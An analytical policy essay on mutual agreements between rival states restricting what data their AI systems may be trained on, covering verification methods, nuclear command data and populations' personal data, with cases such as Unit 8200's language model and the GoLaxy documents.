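# Mutual restrictions on what data adversaries' AI systems may be trained on

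## What an agreement on training data would restrict

A mutual data restriction is a commitment by two or more states not to train specified AI models on specified data. Two nuclear powers might promise not to train military AI on records of their missile-warning and launch systems, for example, or two rivals might promise not to train models on the medical and financial records of each other's citizens. Arms control has long capped weapons, banned substances and opened sites to inspectors, but training data is harder to control. It weighs nothing, anyone who holds it can copy it perfectly, and a trained model contains no separate file of it for an inspector to find. Most published proposals for AI treaties limit computing power instead, so much of the evidence on data restrictions comes from laws, experiments and verification systems built for other purposes.

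### How data gets into a model

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training sets these numbers automatically. In pretraining, the first and usually largest round of training, a program feeds the model an enormous collection of text, code or images. With text, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). After each batch, the program adjusts the parameters slightly in a direction that would have improved the model's predictions. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming and much else, because these help it predict. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training that adjusts the parameters further to fit the model to a purpose, for example by using a few thousand worked examples or rewards for good answers.

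A model can also take in data while in use. A user can paste a report into the prompt, or connect the model to a database that it searches before answering. Neither changes the model's parameters, so a ban on training would not cover them, and an officer could give a secret record to a model whose developer had fully obeyed the ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, excludes prompting from its definition of development methods for this reason. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led from the research organisation RAND, counts prompts and outputs as data alongside training data. Negotiators could restrict training data alone or include prompts and outputs,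 though the wider version means monitoring every use of a model.

A ban on training with certain data would still allow that data to be used in prompts. Prompting is only a partial substitute if the aim is to stop a model from absorbing the patterns of a whole archive, since one input holds a limited amount of text. The gap matters more if the agreement is meant to keep machines away from launch decisions, which a ban on training does little to achieve by itself.

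### Denial, abstention and mutual restriction

In data denial, a state tries to stop a rival from obtaining data but makes no commitments about its own training. The classic case is the American Atomic Energy Act, which treats nuclear weapon designs as secret by default. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the Act as a precedent for securing AI algorithms and valuable training data.

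One-sided abstention is when a state or company leaves data out of its own training regardless of what others do. For example, AI developers already filter child sexual abuse material out of their training sets. Scher points out that outsiders typically do not verify this filtering.

Under a mutual data restriction, each party abstains because the others do, so each must show the others that it has abstained. Data denial relies entirely on secrecy, which makes this harder to show. Baker and colleagues note that a state that restrains itself alone may weaken its own industry and still face the same hazard from everyone else's systems, which is the reason to accept the burden of a mutual agreement. This reason is strongest when the data confers a real advantage; if it confers little, a state may as well abstain alone and avoid inspections. The same restriction can also require unequal sacrifices,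 since a state with a large archive gives up more than a state with none.

### What a clause would have to specify

Scher's catalogue of verification methods describes, in a single sentence, something close to a limit on training data. An agreement might require that coding tokens make up no more than 5 per cent of a model's training data, and that the finished model score below some threshold on tests of AI research skill. These limits are meant to keep anyone from building a system that could automate AI research. Inspectors would identify the training data and classify it as code or non-code.

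Negotiators could define the restricted data by content (such as code), by origin (everything that a named warning system has produced), or by list (specific files). Content categories suit automatic classifiers but produce borderline cases. A rule based on origin depends on provenance, the documented history of a dataset, and the party under suspicion usually keeps the documents. A list is exact, but writing one reveals to the rival which secrets exist. Hash commitments, short fingerprints of files given in advance, reduce that problem but do not eliminate it.

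A total ban is also harder to check by sampling than a cap. To check a 5 per cent cap on code in a hypothetical training set of ten billion documents, an inspector could draw 10,000 documents at random and estimate the share of code to within about half a percentage point. If the clause instead bans an archive of 10,000 documents and the trainer includes all of it, the archive makes up one millionth of the set, and a random sample of a million documents has a 37 per cent chance of missing it entirely (0.999999 to the power of one million). Software can scan the whole set, provided that the inspector actually receives all of it. Baker and colleagues describe the same difficulty in terms of computing. They treat a rule on 90 per cent of a leading model's training data as within the scope of their methods, but not necessarily a rule on 100 per cent, because a developer could break that rule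 with very little computing.

Then there is the question of which models the clause covers. The usual device is a threshold of computing power. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer) and monitor those above 10²². For a data ban, even the lower figure is far too high. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. To fine-tune a model of 100 billion parameters on an archive of ten million tokens therefore takes

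6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

less than a thousandth of the monitored level. A hundred passes through the archive would still stay under it. The draft's own estimate is that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach 10²² FLOP in about a week; at that speed, one pass takes some six minutes. Whether one pass would teach the model much is another matter, but a data clause would have to attach to the model itself, so that every later round of training on a covered model counts, however small.

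Some military systems would fall below any size limit. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes Ukrainian military models with only millions of parameters. It also describes Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A clause covering such systems would have to define them by military purpose, which is much harder to measure than size. It would also need a rule for existing models, which may already have been trained on the banned data.

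An agreement could forbid collecting the data, training on it, passing it on, or some combination. If it forbids only training, each state may keep the data, and a breach then takes only a decision and a little computing time. A ban on collection would give more warning but would also restrict espionage, which states are unlikely to give up. Restricting transfers matters because a state could otherwise have a contractor or an ally train the model. Scher and colleagues address the domestic part of this problem for large training runs by having each party promise neither to conduct them nor to permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, can pass on content from the data without any transfer of the original files.

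Finally, the clause has to specify what evidence each party must provide. The Biological Weapons Convention set up no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union, while a party to it, secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party must report all its training code and training data before any run above the monitored level. Staff of the treaty's technical body get supervised, logged access to the data and may refuse permission for the run if that access is insufficient.

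### Why absence is harder to prove than use

In verification, the party that trains a model and makes a claim about it is called the Prover, and the party that checks the claim is called the Verifier. One good trace is enough to show that a model learned from a document, but even that is hard to establish. The common statistical test, membership inference, checks whether a model responds to an item as it would to something from its training set. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the test is unsound as proof, because its rate of false alarms depends on how the model would have behaved without the item, and nobody can efficiently retrain a large model to find out. They accept proofs based on specially planted "canary" items, watermarked data, or passages extracted from the model.

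None of these can show that a model was not trained on a particular text. A model that fails to reproduce a launch manual may never have been trained on it, but it may also have learned the manual's content without its wording, or later training may have suppressed its ability to reproduce the text.

An exclusion claim, the claim that a developer did not train on specified data, needs a complete account of the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term Proof-of-Training-Data for any protocol that convinces a Verifier which data produced a given set of weights. With such a proof, the Verifier can check an exclusion claim by searching the training record for the banned data. If the record didn't have to be complete, a developer could hand over a truthful record of 99.9 per cent of a run and leave out the part that used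 the banned data.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, observe that statistical methods are poor at catching undeclared additions to the training data, because a model can show every expected sign of the declared data and still have learned from other data. Their system records each training step and tests the record by replay, which means re-running randomly chosen steps. It protects against a trainer who falsely claims to have withheld a sample when the Verifier has access to both the model and the training data, but that access is what rival states dispute.

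*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public data trust, already included a step to verify that a developer had used no other dataset. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed proving that a dataset was not used in training as a task for future research.

### Four questions for a Verifier

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of rules on large-scale AI into four subgoals, which match the four things a Verifier must find out to check a claim that a model was never trained on banned data.

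| Question | Subgoal in Baker and colleagues | How a party could break a data ban |
|---|---|---|
| Are the declared records true? | 1.A: the Prover did the development it declared | Leave the banned archive out of the record of a run |
| Is the declared data permitted? | 1.B: declared models, data and code have the required properties | Declare the archive and hope that inspectors overlook it |
| Did the declared computers do anything else? | 2.A: no undeclared large-scale use of declared clusters | Fine-tune the model again, off the record, in a known data centre |
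| Are there undeclared computers? | 2.B: no undeclared large-scale clusters | Train in a hidden facility |

A Prover intent on cheating will choose the route with the lowest risk of detection, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch a false record 95 times in 100 but a hidden facility only 20 times in 100, the Prover would hide a facility and face a 20 percent chance of being caught.

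The Verifier also does not always have to see the data. Baker and colleagues would run many of the checks inside protected hardware, such as secure enclaves, which could report whether data complies and reveal little else. But they designed their framework for large-scale computing, which they define as the work of thousands of high-end chips over several months, and the six-minute run on 16 chips falls far below that. For a small archive of secrets, answering the third and fourth questions would require detecting much smaller runs than the framework is designed to catch. A clause on data that is useful only in bulk would fit the framework better.

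### Data in existing treaty proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and their verification. Its policy categories include on-site inspectors, chip registries, satellite surveillance and kill switches, but none limits what training data may contain. Some of the tools would suit such a limit. Four of the eight proposals include cryptographic proof of training, and three include re-running declared workloads.

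The training article in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives inspectors all the training data for monitored runs and allows only approved techniques, but it names no content that a model may not learn from. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works through three goals: locating chips, ruling out large training runs and confirming that tests of models are authentic. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That affirmation concerns the use of AI and does not restrict what a model may learn from.

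The preference for restricting computing power is practical, because advanced chips come from few suppliers and officials can count and license them, whereas stored data takes up very little space. Gupta and Reddie trace the American version of this view to Ben Buchanan, an influential writer on AI policy who considered data "overvalued and overhyped" as a strategic choke point. They object that computing limits miss cheap, specialised weapons built on curated data. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) adds that nobody can define how powerful a model may be without understanding the data behind it. Both objections are good reasons to care about data, but neither makes it easier for rivals to inspect each other's data.

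This literature mentions data restrictions in passing. Baker and colleagues suggest that states might restrict military versions of leading models through limits on data, "e.g., use of weapons data", but warn that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military tasks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) mentions training data among the things developers could share for inspection, though its main hypothesis concerns limits on computing.

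The fullest treatment is *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which examines a proposed security processor that would sit beside an AI chip and produce verifiable statements about the chip's work. A developer could use it to attest whether a model had been trained on particular types of data. A laboratory with dangerous biological data could show that it had analysed the data without training a powerful model on it, provided other measures kept the data from leaving the building. Ordinary chips could be designed to block training on risky biological data, which would confine such training to controlled facilities. Aarne and Petrie also consider capping the size of datasets to keep one state from pulling too far ahead.

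If the processors account for all or nearly all significant work in a data centre, its owner can credibly say that no significant forbidden training took place there. The processors provide no evidence about data centres that lack them.

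## Nuclear command data

A nuclear command, control and communications system is the network a state uses to watch for attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its nuclear forces. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite estimates that the US network has more than 200 component systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, describes its purpose as an "always/never rule", meaning that the weapons must always be available exactly as the president orders and that nobody must ever be able to use them without that order.

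Rivals could restrict AI training on nuclear command data in two ways. An own-data ban would stop each state from training AI models on records of its own command system, to limit AI's role in nuclear decisions. A rival-data ban would stop each state from training models on data about the other's command system, to protect the other's leaders and its second-strike forces, the weapons a state relies on to retaliate after an attack.

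### What the systems record

A warning usually begins when a satellite detects the heat of a rocket motor. Ground radars then track the object, and aircraft can fill gaps in coverage. Software compares the readings with preset thresholds, and in the American system it raises an alert only if at least two independent kinds of sensor have detected the threat. Officers in a command centre review the evidence and confer with the president and senior advisers. If the president orders a strike, the command centre sends an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, over several radio and satellite links at once. Very-low-frequency radio carries it to submerged submarines. Crews check the message against codes they hold under seal, and no one can complete a launch alone.

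Each step leaves records, and a model could learn different things from them.

| Data | Examples | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor records | Heat signatures, radar tracks, past false alarms | How to tell a missile from something harmless |
| Force status | Readiness reports, equipment faults, repair logs | When parts will fail, and which forces are out of action |
| Procedures | Alert thresholds, authentication rules, war plans | How the state would respond to a given warning |
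| Message traffic | Test broadcasts, launch-order formats, routing and timing | What communications look like before an alert |
| Exercises | Simulated attacks, war games, officers' decisions | How commanders tend to act under pressure |

Nuclear command data is hard to define because most of the American systems that produce it also serve conventional missions. The AN/TPY-2 radar, for example, tracks ballistic missiles for missile defence whether or not they carry nuclear warheads. A clause covering all the radar's records would also stop a state from using them to train conventional missile defences. If the clause covered only "nuclear" records, the state that owns the radar would decide which records those were.

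### How far AI is already in use

Nuclear command systems used automation long before today's AI. Hays recounts that American warning satellites in the 1970s automatically recognised infrared signatures to distinguish missile plumes from the background. In February 2025, 30 specialists in nuclear and AI policy met at a workshop in Washington. The workshop's report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), places existing American uses of AI mainly in early warning and signals processing. It describes several of them as "classic AI", meaning programs that follow rules written by people. It says the United States is probably exploring machine learning too, but that it was unclear whether the country was considering generative models such as ChatGPT.

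Rule-based programs have no training data, so a ban on training would leave the oldest automation in the warning system unchanged, including any part that could produce a false alarm.

Newer work is under way on peripheral functions. Hays reports that the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI to distinguish missile trajectories in cluttered conditions. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". But as of January 2026, according to Hays, the United States had made no explicit policy decision to use AI at the critical decision points of the nuclear command system.

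Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI has already begun. Because the details are secret, they infer this from official statements and partnerships with AI companies. OpenAI has an agreement with the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, under which researchers with security clearances test its reasoning models on advanced research tasks. Anthropic has a classified collaboration with the same branch of government to evaluate its models' performance and risks in the nuclear domain. These arrangements show that commercial models now run in places where command data could reach them. However, these places are weapons laboratories rather than warning centres, and neither arrangement shows that anyone has trained a model on such data.

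Much less is public about China. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought Beijing and Washington each assume the other is pursuing AI for nuclear purposes to their own detriment.

### Real data on nuclear crises hardly exists

No state has ever had to recognise a real nuclear attack from its warning sensors, so every large attack in the archives comes from an exercise or a simulation. In November 1979, a training tape somehow ended up in an operational American warning computer and caused a false alarm. Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Texas National Security Review, 2025) that an AI system responsible for combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack for a real one. A realistic tape is designed to contain everything the sensors would report in a real attack. Somebody had to look outside the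 sensor data to recognise the false alarm, and a larger archive of the same kind of data would not have helped.

The same shortage affects any model meant to advise on a crisis. It would have to learn from histories, war games and invented scenarios, and nobody could check its advice against enough real outcomes. The workshop's participants rated AI as riskiest where the stakes are high, ground truth is scarce and people have little chance to check the result. They noted that war planning in particular would need large amounts of data based on fact rather than theory.

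Real data from ordinary days, by contrast, is plentiful. Sensors constantly record space debris, reflected sunlight, satellite launches and missile tests, and these records help reduce false alarms. A warning model that examines 1,000 events a day and wrongly flags one in 100,000 will raise a false alarm about every 100 days. For its owner to be 95 per cent confident that the true false-alarm rate is below one in a million, the model would have to process about three million harmless events without a false alarm, which is more than eight years of records. But no amount of this data can show how often the model would miss a real attack.

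Very little real evidence about nuclear crises exists, so a ban on command data would mostly remove evidence about normal operation.

### Banning a state's own command data

An own-data ban is attractive mainly because it could reassure each side about the other. The Federation of American Scientists warns that governments may assume the worst about each other's automation, such as that a rival has connected its missiles directly to its warning sensors, and may act on that assumption in a crisis. If each government could believe that the other had not trained AI on its warning and launch records, both would have less reason to fear a mistake by the other's machines.

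A ban on states training AI on their own nuclear command data would mainly restrict the uses that specialists consider safest, not the ones that cause the most worry. Hays rates predictive maintenance, equipment monitoring and training simulators as low risk. The high-risk uses are strikes without human authorisation, launch-on-warning decisions driven by opaque models, and crisis advice that officers treat as authoritative because they have no time to question it. A maintenance model learns from fault records and repair logs, so it would be of little use without them. A crisis adviser could be a general-purpose model that has never trained on command records and receives the latest sensor report in its prompt, in which case the ban would not affect it.

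The ban could also leave a state with a worse warning model instead of none. AI systems often struggle when real conditions differ from those in training, and a model trained only on simulated skies would not have processed data on real debris and sunlight before it was put into use. If the state deployed it anyway, the ban would have raised the risk of a false alarm. A more direct remedy for false alarms, which Lin mentions without endorsing, is for a state to give up its silo-based missiles, so that it no longer has to choose between launching them on a warning and losing them.

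Negotiators could exempt repair logs and raw sensor records, and ban only war plans, launch procedures, message traffic and officers' decisions in alerts and exercises. This narrower ban would have much smaller drawbacks, but it would also have little effect on what models can do, because so few real crisis records exist and a state can simulate more. It would be useful mainly as a signal of intentions.

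Each state would give up something different. The United States and Russia operate command systems that date from the Cold War and presumably hold long archives. The workshop's participants judged much of the American system too old to support AI in operations immediately, so the United States would give up an archive that it cannot yet fully use. China, according to Saltini and colleagues, has a simpler system with no Cold War hardware to refit, and can adopt modern technology quickly. It might therefore give up a head start.

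Every state could easily cheat, because each already holds its command data and the computers to train on it in secret, and no file would have to cross a border or even leave the building. Secrecy rules already keep most command data out of commercial models, and an AI company could truthfully attest that its public model had never been trained on any. But officials with clearances could still fine-tune a copy of that model on the data, using a classified network. The same secrecy rules would forbid the state to show foreign inspectors what was on that network.

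The clause would also need a rule on testing. A developer barred from training on an archive of false alarms could still test twenty versions of a model against it and keep the one that performs best. Selecting a model this way is a weak form of training on the archive, and to outsiders it would look like responsible quality control.

### Banning data about the rival's command system

A rival-data ban addresses the fear that AI will make a disarming first strike possible. Submarines with nuclear missiles are hard to find, so states count on them to survive an attack and retaliate. Lin points out that an adversary who combined AI with advanced sensors might locate them, and would then be more tempted to strike first. The same reasoning applies to mobile missile launchers, command posts, and the few people who can authorise a launch. Intercepted signals, satellite images and records of officials'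 movements could help train a model that finds them.

States whose forces are easiest to find would gain most from a ban. Some participants in the workshop attributed the growth of China's arsenal to worry about whether its forces would survive, and thought that American use of AI to analyse sensor data and images could threaten its mobile launchers. China's missile submarines are also noisier than American ones. The United States would therefore give up more under a ban, since it would lose a capability that China fears. It would still get something in return, because its own system depends on one person with the sole authority to order a launch and on about ten fixed transmitter sites that broadcast to submerged submarines. India and Pakistan may be the best match, since each would gain roughly as much as the other. Both have command centres close to their political capitals and relatively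 little infrastructure, which Saltini and colleagues say raises concerns about single points of failure.

The ban matters only for data that a rival has stolen or can observe from outside. Data denial already keeps the rival from training on secrets it never obtains.

Its scope is hard to set, however. Recordings of a submarine's engine and photographs of a missile launcher on a road are not command data. A clause limited to the command system would protect communications, command posts and leaders, but would do little to protect the submarines in Lin's example. A clause extended to any data that might reveal nuclear forces would cover ocean recordings and satellite images, which have many civilian uses.

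A state could also get much of the benefit without using the banned data. It could train a listening model on recordings of its own submarines and then use it to search for the other side's, probably with some loss of accuracy. It could train an image model on published photographs of missile launchers. The Zhousidun dataset of American and allied destroyers shows how specific a dataset on a rival's equipment can be.

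The most serious loss would be in early warning. An American warning model needs examples of Russian missiles to recognise them, and the best available examples are recordings of Russian test launches. Those recordings come from American sensors and describe Russian forces, so both bans would cover them unless negotiators wrote an exemption. A broad ban on rival data would also hamper models that count silos and submarines in satellite images. Such counts have supported arms control for decades.

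Cheating here would be even harder to detect than under an own-data ban. Intelligence agencies hide what they have collected, often because disclosing it would reveal a source. The state that the ban protects does not know which of its secrets the rival holds, and it would have to describe those secrets to ask whether they were in a training set. The risk of deception discourages cheating a little, because the protected state controls many of the signals it emits and could plant false ones. A model trained on intercepted traffic may therefore have learned what that state wanted it to learn. Agencies have long dealt with deception, though, and few would give up a promising source because of it.

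### The case that nobody could verify an agreement

Lin's article argues that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command, or for any other military purpose, would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Nuclear arms control worked because a state could generally see what it was limiting. Satellites observed missile silos, submarines under construction and missile tests. AI work happens indoors, and civilian concerns drive most of it. In Lin's view, on-site inspectors would not help much, because nobody can tell what a computer is doing without viewing the code actually running on it, and a determined adversary could easily disguise the purpose of that code. A state would also have to give up useful civilian and military capabilities in exchange for a promise it could not check.

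Lin writes about the deployment of AI. A restriction on training data is in one respect harder to check than one on deployment, because an inspector who knew exactly what a program did would still not know what data it was trained on.

Lin is too quick to treat inspection of the code as the only option, since security processors of the kind that Aarne and Petrie describe would report on a chip's work without an inspector having to read the code. These processors would be of limited use for command data, however. They would have to sit in some of the most secret computers a state owns, and a government that will not let foreign inspectors near those computers has no obvious reason to install chips that a foreign government trusts. A manual of launch procedures is also so short that fine-tuning a model on it would fall below the scale that the framework of Baker and colleagues covers.

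Another reply is that how much evidence a rival needs depends on what a state could gain by cheating. A state that secretly trains on its own sensor records probably gets more accurate warnings, which may make its rival safer, though they could also lead the state to automate more of its response. If it secretly trains on data about the rival's command system, it may gain the ability to strike first and win. Modest evidence of compliance might therefore be enough for a ban on training on a state's own data, but a ban on training on a rival's data would need evidence that no existing method can provide.

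Lin's recommendations are consistent with this. Lin discusses verification for agreements to reduce the threat of a pre-emptive strike, which is the purpose of a rival-data ban. For the risks of a state's own use of AI, Lin recommends self-restraint and offers criteria for it. For example, AI is less risky where people have time to review its output, where they can compare the output with a clear ground truth, and where the rest of the system can keep working if the AI fails. A state has good reasons to follow this advice whatever its rival does, so an agreement would add little to one-sided abstention beyond a public promise.

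A public promise may still be useful. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that nuclear powers set up dedicated channels on AI, starting with confidence-building measures and shared terminology before attempting more ambitious agreements. In such talks, a state could tell its rival which warning functions use trained models and which use fixed rules, without handing over any data. The rival could not confirm this, but it would have a specific claim to compare with its own intelligence.

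### What governments have agreed

The United States says that a human will stay "in the loop" for any action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending nuclear use. Britain has promised to maintain human political control of its weapons, and France has endorsed wording similar to the American promise. The word "informing" seems to extend the American promise beyond the launch decision to the warning that the president receives. Lin nevertheless finds such promises too vague. A fully automated chain could run from the satellites to a confident recommendation to the president, and a human would still formally be in the loop, with only the machine's output to go on.

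The affirmation by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 is narrower than the American promise. According to the Chinese account that Lin quotes, they emphasised "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons" but did not mention warning systems or targeting.

In February 2026, the United States and China both declined to sign an international declaration on military AI that other governments endorsed, so it does not commit either country on data or anything else.

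After a summit between Trump and Xi in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The Chinese statement was a single page with few details. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence".

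The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and accounts of the meeting differ slightly. The official Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes to Xi alone the statement that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout records no agreement on military AI.

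The American version comes from a television interview that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", where SI stands for super intelligence. He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". "Any military decisions" covers much more than "major military actions", and negotiators would have to choose between them in a written agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

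Russia joined the United States and China in a joint declaration in Shenzhen the same day. The three countries repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher's summary in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) lists reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, limits on international courts and the old vow against nuclear war, but not AI.

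All the American and Chinese statements on AI concern human control, safety risks or the handling of incidents. Neither Xinhua's readout of the Shenzhen meeting nor the agency reports on the September and November summits mention training data. The political mood does not favour extending the commitments to training data soon. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), and Bessent called the technological lead of American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Under the current statements, either government could train a warning model on its entire command archive, and on everything its spies have learned about the other's, without breaking its commitments, as long as a human gave the order to use nuclear weapons.

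## Populations' personal data

Personal data is plentiful and much of it is for sale, unlike nuclear command data, which is scarce and closely guarded. A state can gather data on a rival's population by intercepting phone calls, stealing medical files, buying phone location histories or copying what people post online. Under a mutual restriction, each state would promise not to train AI models on such data about the other's people.

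A ban on training would still allow a model to look up the data in a database, so the promise would change more if the model could only use the data by learning from it in training.

### What a model could do with the data

Identifying people takes hardly any AI. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), an American rule on data exports, gives several examples. Journalists obtained 3.6 billion location points from a data broker, a company that trades in personal data. They traced the movements of tens of thousands of military and security officials and worked out their homes, workplaces and hobbies. WIRED reporters tracked up to 189 devices inside Büchel Air Base in Germany, where the United States reportedly stores nuclear weapons. If a phone is at one address at night and inside a base during the day, an analyst with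 a database can tell where its owner lives and works.

Prediction depends much more on training. A program can learn which patterns of calls or movements tend to come before a protest or an attack only from many people's records, so excluding those records would make prediction substantially harder. But these events are rare. Suppose that 300 people in a population of three million are planning attacks, and that a model correctly classifies 99 per cent of both attackers and everyone else. It would flag 297 attackers and about 30,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a hundred would be right. A government that wanted to stop attacks would have to investigate everyone flagged, though one that mainly wanted to frighten people might not mind the errors.

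A general-purpose model can already write persuasive messages in almost any style, and an operator can paste a target's profile into the prompt. Training on a population's private messages would improve the model's use of slang, dialect and local references. Health records can show who is vulnerable to blackmail, though an agency interested in one official only needs to read that person's file, without training a model on it. A genome also carries information about relatives who never gave a sample.

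### The Israeli model built on intercepted calls

In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was developing a language model and training it on millions of intercepted Palestinian conversations. The Guardian's version, published in the Irish Examiner as *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, describes the conversations as phone calls and text messages.

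The evidence that the model existed is good. Three Israeli security sources confirmed it, and an intelligence officer, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, had spoken about it at a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024. Sayedoff claimed to lead the project and said the aim was to collect all the Arabic data the state had ever had. Only one source gave the size of the training set, 100 billion words. Training was still under way in the second half of 2024, and the journalists could not establish whether the army had deployed the model. The army did not deny the report, but declined to answer specific questions because it said the information was sensitive.

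The intercepted data gave the model examples of spoken Arabic dialects that would have been hard to get elsewhere. According to Sayedoff, existing models could process formal Arabic but not these dialects. One security source said such speech hardly exists online in the necessary quantity, so even a call telling someone to come outside was "gold" for training. A developer could instead pay volunteers to record conversations, but 100 billion words would take about 11 million hours at 150 words a minute. Public models have improved much since then, so the gap may be smaller now.

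Much of the model's expected value, however, lies in retrieval. Ori Goshen heads the Israeli company AI21 Labs, some of whose employees worked on the project as reservists. He thought the main benefit of such models for an intelligence agency was that an officer could ask whether two people had ever met and get an answer drawn from scattered sources. This requires an archive to search, which Unit 8200 has. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* describes a store of everyday calls on Microsoft's cloud, in operation since 2022. Three sources from the unit said the store had helped to prepare airstrikes. A ban on training would have made the model worse at Arabic but left the army with the whole archive.

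Unit 8200 already used smaller models to find people whose words suggested "troublemaking" and to predict who might throw stones at soldiers. Earlier investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call covered Lavender, a separate program that marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants because they shared characteristics with known ones. The army bombed many of them, although it knew the program was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. In the West Bank, intelligence sources worried less about accuracy than about the number of arrests the models made possible.

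A training run on this much text is easier to detect than one on a launch manual. At about 1.5 tokens per word, a single pass through 100 billion words with a model of 100 billion parameters takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹¹ = 9 × 10²² FLOP,

which is nine times the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. The 16 chips that could run through a small secret archive in six minutes would need about nine weeks. A model of 7 billion parameters would take them only four or five days, though, and would stay just under the monitored level.

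### The profiles attributed to GoLaxy

GoLaxy is a Beijing company founded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research institution. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link in April 2025 to 399 pages of what looked like the company's internal documents. A disgruntled employee appears to have leaked them. Most are undated, and the rest are mainly from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

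GoLaxy's documents became public in August 2025 through The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare*. The company claims to hold profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress and to track more than 2,000 other American public figures. It also describes a propaganda system that picks out influential people online and writes messages to suit them. In Hong Kong, it claims to have narrowed 180,000 Twitter users to about 3,000 key actors.

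The Taiwanese data covers a whole population. *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (The Online Citizen, 2026) summarises an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a Taipei research group, which found about 23 million household registration records from closed databases, along with detailed files on 170 politicians. Taipei Times (2026) also reported on the politicians' files. Accounts of the American data conflict. The Online Citizen describes information on all members of the 117th Congress, which had 535 voting members, while The New York Times describes information on 117 people, so one of them has probably misread the number.

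GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing psychological profiling, and said it had done no work on Hong Kong or elections. It said its products rely mainly on open-source data and that it does not specially collect data on American officials. Axios could not verify the documents, which were not yet public when it published *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). Goldstein and Benson have since put them online in *The GoLaxy Documents*. But former American officials told The New York Times that US intelligence had confirmed GoLaxy's work for Chinese security agencies, and the company deleted references to its government work from its website after the newspaper contacted it.

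There is much less evidence of any effect. American officials saw no sign of a GoLaxy campaign in the United States, and nobody has shown that its campaigns in Taiwan or Hong Kong changed opinions. James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese information operations, said the field has few good examples of success.

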